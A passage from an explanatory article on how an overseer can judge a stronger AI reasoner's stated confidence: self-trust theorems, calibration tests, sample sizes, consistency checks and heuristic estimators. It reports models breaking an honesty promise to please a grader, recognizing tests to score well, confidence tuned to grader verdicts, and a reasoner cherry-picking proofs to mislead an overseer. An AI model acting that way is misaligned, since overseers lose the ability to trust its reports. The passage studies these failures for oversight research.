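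The paper lists human trust in AI systems as one application. The standard is whether people who built an AI according to some proposal would have cause to wish they had built it differently. This covers what a system does as well as what it believes. But if a weaker overseer can evaluate only a few simple modifications, and none looks like an improvement, the reasoner counts as trusted however poor its judgement is.

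The theorems concern agents that follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it made its observations. For example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An ordinary agent that has seen heads would rather keep the $10, so before the toss it can't trust its later self to pay and has a reason to rewrite itself. An updateless agent would pay even after seeing heads, so it has no such reason to rewrite itself.

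Demski and colleagues prove three main theorems:

1. An agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. The proof assumes that the results depend only on how the agent behaves. Any policy with self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that behaves in the same way without it.
2. An agent that chooses one response at a time never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its separate choices are well coordinated.
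3. The same holds under several more detailed assumptions, which let the agent reason about its later choice without knowing what that choice will be.

The paper describes the first theorem as unsatisfying because it involves only one decision, so no version of the agent has to trust another. A realistic agent must do new thinking when it meets a new situation.

The coordination problem in the second theorem arises when an agent has to choose twice between a red and a green button, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, red is the better choice each time, so it gets $5 rather than $10. The theorem assumes that such cases don't occur. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it amounts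 to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.

The third theorem comes closest to the overseer's problem. It considers a modification that would force the later self to take a particular action. The proof runs as follows:

1. By a fairness assumption, forcing the action is worth as much as only appearing to force it when the later self was going to take that action anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best possible combination of a present action and a later one.
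3. By an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax, that combination is worth no more than taking the best present action and letting the later self take whichever action its calculation picks out as best.
4. The agent knows that its later self chooses by such a calculation, and a further assumption ensures that the calculation looks for the same thing. So this is worth the same as taking the best present action without modifying anything.

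The self-trust theorems depend mostly on an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. Suppose the later self will choose between A, which the agent now values at 0.6, and B, which it values at 0.5. The agent has not finished comparing them and thinks there is a 20% chance that the calculation will pick B. If seeing which option is picked would not change how the agent values A and B, leaving the choice open is worth 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58. Forcing A is worth 0.6, so the agent would rather modify its later self to choose A. The assumption rules this out by requiring the agent to value the open choice at 0.6 or more.

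Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is. They consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle, because the agent need not predict its later action but must estimate that action's value as well as if it could predict it. A human overseer would have to value "whatever the reasoner chooses" at least as highly as the best specific instruction the overseer could give, but whether the reasoner's choices are that good is most of what the overseer was trying to find out.

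The theorems also use the same probabilities and the same measure of utility for the trusting agent and the trusted one. A human and an AI may share neither, so applying the theorems to humans remains a goal. The paper calls its results mathematical sketches and says that such theorems are still far from offering significant practical advice. In the third theorem, each modification can change only one response and cannot lead to further modifications. The proof also needs probabilities that describe themselves, and the scheme by Christiano and colleagues that could supply them is not computable.

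Logical induction does not yet fill the gap, for two reasons. An updateless agent judges its actions by its earliest beliefs, but a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. A full description of the inductor's later beliefs is also too long to be one of the sentences it has assigned probabilities to so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a version of logical induction that addresses the second problem, and the paper presents it in an appendix.

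### Later work

A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces the strongest assumption with an approximate one. If the agent undervalues the open choice by at most ε, it prefers a self-modification by at most ε, because the later steps of the proof do not enlarge the error. In the example with A and B, ε would be 0.02. The manuscript then argues that if an agent learns from repeated decisions, its average error approaches zero.

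This argument still needs a condition on how the agent's choices in different situations relate to one another. One option is that what the agent does in one situation gives no information about what it does in another. The manuscript also offers a weaker condition that the agent could check for itself, but this supports only a weaker claim to optimality. In either case, the agent may still strongly prefer to modify itself on rare occasions, even if the average approaches zero. One such occasion could be enough if the modification were permanent. Demski and colleagues expect realistic theorems to exclude permanent changes, because an agent cannot learn from consequences it never finishes observing.

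In *coherent care*, an essay written in preparation for a further theorem, Demski examines the shared starting beliefs. Updateless decision theory needs a prior, a set of probabilities held before any observation, and a decision problem does not include one. Demski considers this especially problematic when the two parties describe the world in different concepts, a case that matters for trust between humans and AIs. If the reasoner uses concepts the overseer lacks, the overseer's prior may not assign any probability to the claims the reasoner's decision depends on. One possible remedy is to let an agent's state include a prior that can change along with its concepts.

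Some researchers doubt that safety requires theorems about unlimited self-modification. A system with a fixed learning algorithm might still become very capable as it learns, and nobody would have to approve new versions of the algorithm. Others reply that if nobody understands what the system has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains planning processes that would build their own successors. Keeping the algorithm fixed also does not show that the system's credences deserve trust. Even if the overseer's inductor ran unchanged forever, conditioning it on "PA is inconsistent" would still make it almost certain that a harmless program will delete the file.

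## Testing stated confidence on questions that get answered

An idealized overseer would eventually learn how far to trust another reasoner's 99%, but the theorems don't bound how long this takes. A real overseer can learn something sooner by asking the reasoner for probabilities on questions that will soon be answered, then comparing those probabilities with the answers. In the server example, the reasoner could judge thousands of programs, and the company could then run each one on a copy of the file, where a deletion does no harm.

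### Choosing the questions and recording the probabilities

The overseer first has to decide which questions the test covers. This decision sets the limits of local trust, which means relying on a reasoner about some subjects and not others. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of language models, found that a model's overconfidence depended on the task. A good record on short programs is therefore weak evidence about long ones, and the test programs should be a random sample of the kind the company runs. The overseer should also set the test's scope before seeing any results, since anyone who sets it afterwards can leave out the failures.

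The reasoner then states its probabilities before it can know the answers. Total Trust concerns estimates made while the overseer is still unsure of the truth, and if the reasoner has seen the answers, a good score shows only that it can look things up. Forecasts of future events meet this requirement automatically. If somebody has already answered a question, the answer must not be public. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 theoretical physics problems with unpublished answers. A specialist could typically solve one in about a day or less. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for *ConfidenceBench* and kept them private.

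ConfidenceBench counts a refusal as a random guess among the four options with 25% confidence. Dropping refusals would make models that refuse mostly on hard questions look better than they are.

The overseer should write down its own decisions at this stage as well, before hearing the reasoner's probabilities. Otherwise there will be nothing to compare the reasoner with.

### Comparing claims with outcomes

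Once the answers are in, the overseer groups the claims by stated probability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe three standards for a weather forecaster, the strictest of which comes from the statistician Philip Dawid:

- The average forecast matches the overall share of rainy days.
- The two also match on the days when the forecast was above some threshold.
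- For every t, it rains on a share t of the days with a forecast of exactly t.

The last standard corresponds to Reflection. To test the threshold conditions of Total Trust, the overseer takes all the claims given a probability of at least 0.9 and checks whether at least 90% of them were true, then does the same for 0.99 and 99%. It tests the "at most" conditions in the same way.

The choice of groups can change the verdict. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked AI models 41 questions about an invented set of finance and insurance documents, three times each, and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. With only the relevant documents available, the results for two of the models were:

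| Model and stated confidence | Answers | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5, 80–89 | 20 | 86% | 65% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5, 90–100 | 97 | 94.5% | 95% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, 90–100 | 123 | 98.5% | 83% |

Fable 5 fails the exact test, because the answers it gave with confidence in the 80s were right far less often than it stated. It still meets the "at least" condition at 80%, since 105 of its 117 answers at or above that level (90%) were right. Like the forecaster Alice, it offsets some overconfident claims with more reliable ones. GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer a confidence of at least 90% and was right 83% of the time, so it fails the "at least" condition at 90%.

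### Comparing the payoffs of decisions

The overseer's main concern is whether delegating does at least as well as deciding alone. To test this directly, it needs a payoff for each outcome. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for exams that also works here. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

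p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. For t = 0.99 it is 99 points, which fits a company that would lose 99 times as much from a deleted file as it gains from a run.

Suppose the reasoner gives 400 of the test programs a probability of at least 0.99 of being safe. If two of them delete the file, approving all 400 earns 398 − 2 × 99 = 200 points. With four deletions the total is 0, and with five it is −100. An overseer who cannot judge the programs and refuses them all earns 0, so it gains from delegating only if fewer than four of the 400 delete the file. An overseer who would have approved 250 safe programs and no dangerous ones on its own earns 250 points, which is more than the reasoner earns with two deletions.

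The overseer should repeat the comparison with other penalties, because a reasoner can pass at one threshold and fail at another. The overseer can also score a third policy: hear the reasoner's probability, correct it and then decide. To keep that comparison fair, the overseer should work out the correction on one half of the questions and score the policy on the other half.

### How many questions it takes

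Suppose a reasoner states 90% and the overseer wants to notice if only 85% of these claims are true. A common design accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, counting errors in both directions, and asks for an 80% chance of detecting the problem. The number of claims needed is about

n = (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15))² / 0.05² ≈ 315.

The square roots measure how much a single result varies, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error risks. All 315 claims have to be stated at 90% confidence, so a test that also covers other confidence levels will need more. Telling 99% from 98% in the same way takes about 980 claims.

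When errors are rare, it is easier to calculate how long an error-free record must be. If the true error rate is e, the chance of n independent claims without an error is (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>, which falls below 5% when n is about 3/e. An overseer therefore needs 299 claims without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to be equally confident that it is below 1 in 10,000. If the overseer decides beforehand to allow one error, the 1 in 10,000 bound requires about 47,000 claims.

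These tests reject many reasoners that should pass. A reasoner that errs once in 1,000 claims has a tenth of the error rate that a 1% limit allows, but only a 74% chance of getting through 299 claims without an error.

In TheoPhysEval, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web. If the problems are a fair sample of their kind, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 89% to 99.9%. This is strong evidence that the model can do such calculations, many of which would take experts in neighbouring fields far longer than a day, but it doesn't show whether the model fails once in ten problems or once in a thousand. Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once and warn that another run could give different results.

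### Searching for biased subsets

A reasoner can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on the cases that matter. Suppose it assigns each of 1,000 programs a 90% probability of being safe, and 900 of them prove safe. Half of the programs are short, and 99% of those are safe, but only 81% of the long ones are. An overseer who mostly runs long programs would then mostly be relying on 90% confidence in programs that are safe only 81% of the time.

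Logical inductors cannot stay biased forever on any subset of claims that an efficient program can pick out. Multicalibration, a standard from machine learning, is the finite counterpart of this guarantee. The overseer lists groups of questions in advance, which may overlap, such as long programs, programs that use the network and programs in an unusual language. The reasoner is multicalibrated if, within every group and at every level of confidence, the share of true claims is within a chosen margin of the stated probability. In practice, the overseer leaves out any pairing of group and confidence level with too few questions to judge.

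The number of questions needed for each combination of group and confidence level grows slowly as the list of groups gets longer. With one group and one level, the overseer needs about 740 questions to be 95% confident that the measured share is within five percentage points of the true one, by a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality. With twenty groups and ten levels, the overseer needs about 1,800 questions in each of the 200 combinations to have the same confidence in all of them at once. One question can count towards several groups but has only one level of confidence, so the test needs at least 18,000 questions in total. An overseer who instead checks each combination separately, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, should expect about ten false alarms even from a perfect reasoner.

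When the overseer finds a bias, it can correct for it without the reasoner's help. In the example, it would read the reasoner's 90% as 99% for short programs and 81% for long ones. This lowers the average Brier score from 0.09 to 0.0819. Each correction lowers the score by the square of the bias times the share of questions affected. The score cannot fall below zero, so a finite number of corrections removes every bias above the margin.

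Multicalibration requires calibration only within the listed groups, and a weaker overseer may be unable to list the important ones. For example, if programs with a subtle flaw fool the reasoner, an overseer who cannot recognize the flaw cannot put those programs in a group.

### Forecasts by people and AI

Forecasting tournaments come close to this procedure. In early 2026, Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared AI programs ("bots") with ten professional forecasters. The bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the remaining questions, so luck on the 99 shared ones could not affect the choice. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

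The bot team scored 1.25 points per question below the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. Metaculus points out that the lack of a clear difference does not prove that the two groups forecast equally well.

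*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap then shrank to 0.26 points in the summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, much worse than the top ten bots, so adding more reasoners does not always improve a forecast.

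The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from summer 2026. On its ForecastBench test, the institute could not statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. But it had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Some of the test's questions are also generated automatically from data series, which may favour AI systems because they can look up a lot of data quickly.

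An overseer who forecasts less well than these professionals should expect the best AI forecasts to be more accurate than their own on questions like these. That supports delegating many everyday decisions, but it doesn't settle whether to delegate decisions that depend on a 99% threshold, because even if every forecast in the 99-question comparison had been a well-calibrated 99%, we would expect only about one failure.

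### When the answer key is wrong

Testing a stronger reasoner can also expose errors in the reference answers. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6-Astra's answers wrong, then checked with the specialists who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, all of those model answers were right. Two other problems didn't specify which convention to use, so the graders had to accept more than one answer.

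Sánchez had similar trouble with an automatic grader. Two of the 41 questions had answers that contradicted the test's own documents. The grader also rejected correct answers that were formatted differently, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Accepting a few such variants changed 46 verdicts from wrong to right across the six models. In a harder version of the test, which mixed the relevant documents with others, the models had stated a confidence of at least 80 for 72% of the answers initially graded wrong. After a provisional rescoring, the share was about 50%, so confident errors were still common, but the grader had caused part of the apparent overconfidence.

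As reasoners improve, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. If the reasoner errs on 1% of questions and the key on 2%, about two-thirds of the disagreements come from errors in the key. If 1% of the key's answers are wrong, even a perfect reasoner appears to fail 1% of the time, so a test of 30,000 questions cannot show that its error rate is below 1 in 10,000.

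Rechecking only the disagreements creates its own bias, because it can raise the reasoner's score but never lower it. An answer that matches a mistake in the answer key is never rechecked. The overseer should therefore also recheck a random sample of the agreements, without knowing which answers passed. Sánchez did this for 25 answers that the grader had passed and found no mistakes, but with a sample that small, up to about 13% of such passes could still be wrong.

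### Easy tests and hard decisions

Even with a perfect answer key, a test can give the wrong impression if its questions are easier than the decisions that follow. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists had already found in people.

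To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess a person's age at death, given only their sex and an age they had already reached, and to state how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supplied the correct probabilities. For guesses within one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, but the correct probability was 9.6%. Across all difficulties, the average confidence of models built for step-by-step reasoning was close to correct, at 53.5% compared with 54.2%. Ordinary chat models stated 66.5% on average, compared with a correct probability of 52.8%.

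If a reasoner's confidence responds too weakly to difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. These errors can cancel out on a test that includes both, so the reasoner appears well calibrated. In Sánchez's test, GPT-5.6-sol correctly answered every question that required two linked look-ups and two-thirds of those that required five, but its stated confidence never fell below 90. On the easiest questions alone, it would have looked slightly underconfident.

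Questions that get answered quickly are often easy, so an overseer is likely to test a reasoner's stated confidence mostly on easy questions by accident, and then trust it on harder ones. Reporting the results separately for each level of difficulty makes this mistake visible, provided the test includes questions as hard as the real decisions.

### Questions that fail together

The sample sizes above assume that one mistake does not make another more likely. In TheoPhysEval, several problems about electronic structure were linked. With web access, the model GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in its analysis that spread through these problems. This error largely explains why it solved 21 of the 50 problems with web access, compared with 26 without it.

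A simple formula shows how much information such links cost. If n questions come in groups of m, and the results within a group have a correlation of r, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent questions. For example, 315 questions in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 85. An overseer who treats them as 315 will be far too sure of the result.

Repeated answers to the same question may not be independent, which makes a model's true accuracy less certain. Sánchez's 123 answers from GPT-5.6-sol came from 41 questions, each asked three times. If all 123 answers are treated as independent, the model's true accuracy is between about 75% and 89%. If the three answers to each question always agreed, there would be only 41 independent results, and the range would widen to about 69% to 92%. Both ranges exclude the model's stated confidence of 98.5%, but only the narrower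 one excludes 90%.

Asking several reasoners does not reliably solve the problem, because they tend to fail on the same questions. In Sánchez's audit, the six models' results on the buried-document test had an average correlation of 0.43. This fell to 0.21 after the provisional rescoring, which suggests that some of the shared failures were grading errors.

### Hedging

A reasoner can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. For example, one that guesses at random on four-option questions and always states 25% confidence will be right 25% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used this score as a baseline, and five of the 15 models they tested did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

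The Brier score penalizes hedging because it rewards a reasoner for separating true claims from false ones as well as for being calibrated. The payoff comparison also penalizes hedging. If 90% of programs are safe and a reasoner states 90% confidence for every one, an overseer who delegates to it with a 99% threshold runs no programs and gains nothing. The overseer has to score easy questions separately to catch a reasoner that hedges only on those.

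Stated confidence sometimes does not separate right answers from wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a task about an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either slightly misleading or unrelated to whether the answer was right. Average confidence differed widely and consistently between models, so stated confidence mainly indicated which model had answered.

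### What training rewards do to confidence

Part of the overconfidence may come from how developers train and grade models. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated after learning to predict text and less so after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers.

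Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model states an answer and a confidence q, and receives

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the best q to state is p, and the expected reward is then p². Since p² is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, the model gains nothing by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0%. This would not hold for every proper score. The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors without limit, so a model could do better by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating 0%.

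A small, 7-billion-parameter model was trained on questions that require combining several passages of text. After training with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, its stated confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average. With the new reward instead, the error was 3 points, and accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%.

The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six other sets of questions, the ordinary reward had raised the average error from 40 points to 46. The new reward lowered it to 21, which is still far too large for most decisions. A reasoner that passes the test in the domain where it learned to state its confidence may still be unreliable in nearby domains.

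### Confidence trained to please a grader

A reward for calibration depends on the grader's verdict, which is sometimes wrong. A reasoner's best strategy is to state the probability that the grader will mark its answer right. As long as the grader makes no mistakes, this equals the probability that the answer is right, and no test that uses the grader can distinguish a reasoner that predicts verdicts from one that predicts the truth.

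Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two motives for other kinds of behaviour. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training, and trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The more the two copies' behaviour differed in the direction of the grader's preferences, the more the model was following its beliefs about the grader.

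In one test by Højmark and colleagues, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The researchers did not measure stated confidence. But if reinforcement learning makes a model more responsive to what it believes a grader rewards, an overseer has reason to check whether its stated probabilities are forecasts of the grader's verdict.

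In the server example, suppose the company's test marks a program safe if the file still exists after the run, so a program that overwrites the file with zeros passes. If the reasoner understands both the program and the test, a high stated probability of safety means that it is predicting the test's verdict, while a low one suggests that it is predicting what happens to the data. The overseer can check this by adding a few such programs to the test and judging them by hand. But the reasoner may notice that it is being checked. Højmark and colleagues saw some models recognize that a conflict between grader and user was a test, and choose the user's side because they expected that to score well.

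The overseer can run this check only with flaws it already knows about. If nobody has noticed that the test ignores overwritten files, a reasoner that predicts the test's verdict will have a perfect record on programs that overwrite files, and one that predicts the truth will appear to have raised false alarms.

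## Judging confidence on questions nobody can settle in time

Some predictions can't be checked before someone has to act on them. Suppose the company wants the program to look after the file for 25 years. The reasoner gives a probability that the file will survive, and the company has to decide this week. No comparable program has run for that long, and no proof covers the risk that suppliers will go out of business. The overseer can still compare the reasoner's answers with one another, examine its argument for the number, or have a second model challenge it.

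### A sure gain from four answers

Let A be "the server's maker stops supporting it within 25 years" and B be "the operating system's maker stops supporting it within 25 years". The overseer asks four questions in separate sessions, and the reasoner gives A a probability of 0.7, B 0.5, "A or B" 0.9, and "A and B" 0.2.

For any two events, P(A) + P(B) must equal P(A or B) + P(A and B). Here the first sum is 1.2 and the second is 1.1. A ticket on a claim pays 1 if the claim is true. If the reasoner trades tickets at its stated probabilities, a bettor can sell it tickets on A and on B for 1.2 in total, and buy tickets on "A or B" and "A and B" from it for 1.1.

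| What happens | Bettor pays out | Bettor collects | Bettor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Only one of them | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The bookmaker who had computed a digit of π won by knowing more than the buyer. This bettor only needs to know how the four questions are related, not anything about computer companies, so a weaker overseer can be the bettor.

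The gain shows that the answers are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. Lowering either of the first two probabilities by 0.1, or raising either of the last two by 0.1, would remove the contradiction. Simpler checks that test the last two answers separately would have missed it. Given 0.7 and 0.5, "A and B" may have any probability from 0.2 to 0.5, and "A or B" any from 0.7 to 1, and both answers fall within these ranges.

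### What consistency checks have caught

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) began *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* with chess, where programs already played far better than people. One such program, Leela Chess Zero, rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns should not change the rating, but it changed the rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. In one position from a master-level game, playing Leela's own recommended move cut its estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to 0%. A search guided towards contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling.

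Language models did worse. In 10.9% of 175 pairs, the probabilities GPT-4 gave for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions about 1,560 suspects, and for 78 of them it refused bail on the original criminal record but granted it when the researchers made the record worse.

Those models are long out of date, as are the ones tested in a larger follow-up, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024). The paper used ten checks and measured each contradiction by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it. A model failed a check if the contradiction was at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the four-question check on 65% of the sets built from prediction-market questions and 57% of those built from news articles.

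The underlying questions had known answers, so the researchers could ask whether more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the forecasters' Brier scores:

| Measure | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The four-question check | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
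| Errors on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

By this measure, the ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than an exam unrelated to forecasting. A second, statistical measure of inconsistency did better, at 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues point out that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The checks may therefore help an overseer choose between models, but they don't show whether any one model's 99% is right.

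Consistency checks are also easy to game. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they fit together. This made its forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve their consistency on other checks or their accuracy. Fluri and colleagues had found something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large contradictions between opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large differences between paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

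### Coherent and wrong

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks, including the four-question check, where both sides equal 0.5 + 0.5. It fails the check in the table's first row because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

Passing every possible consistency check would not be enough either. A reasoner that is certain how each question will turn out is coherent as long as its predictions could all be true together. For 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions, there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, such sets of predictions, and only one is right. A reasoner could also derive a coherent set of probabilities from a single false premise, such as that this kind of disk never fails. Consistency checks catch carelessness, but they miss false premises and any lie that the reasoner adjusts its other answers to fit. Asking the questions in separate sessions makes such a lie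 harder to maintain, because the reasoner cannot look up its earlier answers.

The size of a contradiction still matters to a company with a 99% threshold. If the reasoner gives the file a 99% chance of surviving and an 11% chance of being lost, the two add up to 110%, just as 50% and 60% do. But the first pair puts the risk of loss at either 1% or 11%, and that difference could reverse the company's decision. The betting measure used by Paleka and colleagues reflects this, giving the first pair a score almost six times as high as the second pair's.

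### Arguments that fall short of proof

An overseer can ask the reasoner for the argument behind its 99%. Suppose the program deletes the file only if two safeguards fail on the same input, and each fails on 1% of inputs. If nothing suggests that the failures are related, a natural estimate of the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If both safeguards turn out to read the same faulty setting, they fail together and the estimate rises to 1 in 100.

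Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) named this way of reasoning in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Someone who can estimate P(A) and P(B) but knows nothing about how A and B are related multiplies the two to estimate P(A and B), then revises the estimate if they find a connection. Mathematicians use this reasoning to estimate how common twin primes are. Near 10,000, about one number in ten is prime, so about one pair (x, x + 2) in a hundred should consist of two primes. The same argument gives the same figure for pairs (x, x + 1), which is badly wrong because one of the two numbers is always even.

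The argument about x and x + 1 would also make it certain that infinitely many such pairs exist. Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities cover only chance, not the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection. If a reasoner bases its 99% confidence on such an argument, the overseer has to allow separately for that possibility.

Arguments of this kind are attractive because they can deal with failures so rare that ruling them out by testing would take tens of thousands of runs. The argument about the safeguards needs only two rates of 1% and a reason to multiply them.

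To make such arguments checkable, Christiano and colleagues propose a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Like a proof checker, it evaluates the arguments it receives and does not look for its own. They list six properties it should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, it should respect proofs, and irrelevant arguments should not change its estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

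Even for small logic circuits, it is difficult to estimate the chance of a given output. In one example with three input bits, treating every gate as independent gives a 30/64 chance that the circuit outputs 1. The true figure is 2/8, because the two gates that feed the output share an input. The paper's best attempt at a general method tracks whichever connections are identified in an argument, but it often produces impossible values, such as probabilities below 0.

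### An estimator that trusts itself

If the reasoner shows that a good argument for the program's safety exists but doesn't produce it, an estimator that trusts itself would still raise its estimate. Löb's theorem blocks the corresponding step for proofs, but Christiano and colleagues remark that it does not seem to apply here, because the estimator only has to treat the existence of an argument for a statement φ as a reason to believe φ, which other reasons may outweigh. It does not have to accept the general rule "if this system supports φ, then φ is true".

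They sketch how such an estimator might become confident that ZFC is consistent:

1. For any finite set of ZFC's axioms, ZFC can prove that the set is consistent. It can also prove that all these proofs exist.
2. An estimator that trusts itself counts the existence of each proof as a strong reason, so it becomes almost sure of each finite set, and then of all of them together.
3. A proof of a contradiction can use only finitely many axioms. If every finite set is consistent, so is ZFC.

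Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out an estimator's self-trust, because that trust is a confident estimate rather than a proof, and a contradiction would overturn it. Christiano and colleagues call the discussion speculative because there is no estimator to examine.

### Not predicting one's own errors

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, looked for a further requirement that would narrow the search. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. An estimator with no arguments should treat each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and estimate the sum as 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 should raise the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Given proofs of all twenty digits, the estimator should output the true sum, 78.

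Before it sees the first proof, the estimator should also expect its next guess to be 90 on average, since otherwise it should change its guess at once. Write G(Y | Π) for its estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. The requirement, which they call iterated estimation, is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Logical inductors satisfy a similar condition in the long run. A related requirement, error orthogonality, also prevents the estimator from predicting its error in one quantity from its estimate of another.

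An estimator could meet the first requirement without being any good at estimating. Whenever someone asks it to estimate its own later estimate, it could recognize the form of the question and return its current estimate. A reasoner could fool an overseer in the same way when asked "what will you think after another week of work?"

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried requiring that an estimator's actual errors average zero over a known range of problems. They ran into trouble on both problems they tested. One was estimating the permanent of a matrix, a number computed from a square grid of numbers. The permanent must be positive if every entry in the grid is positive, but the estimator that met the requirement sometimes gave negative answers. A more natural estimator avoided this but failed the requirement. They concluded that the approach was unlikely to succeed and left open whether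 any formal version of the principle would work. In their October 2024 paper, a heuristic estimator is still a hypothetical algorithm.

In the sum-of-digits example, a reasoner could also mislead a sensible estimator by choosing which digits to prove. Nine of the twenty digits are 5 or more, and they add up to 60. If the reasoner proves only those nine, the estimate becomes 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5, which is further from the true total of 78 than the original guess of 90, even though every proof is valid. Proving only the other eleven digits would give 58.5. Since both sets of proofs exist, learning that there is an argument for a high total should hardly move an estimator that trusts itself. The overseer needs someone with a reason to present the other side.

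### Splitting a claim and pricing the parts

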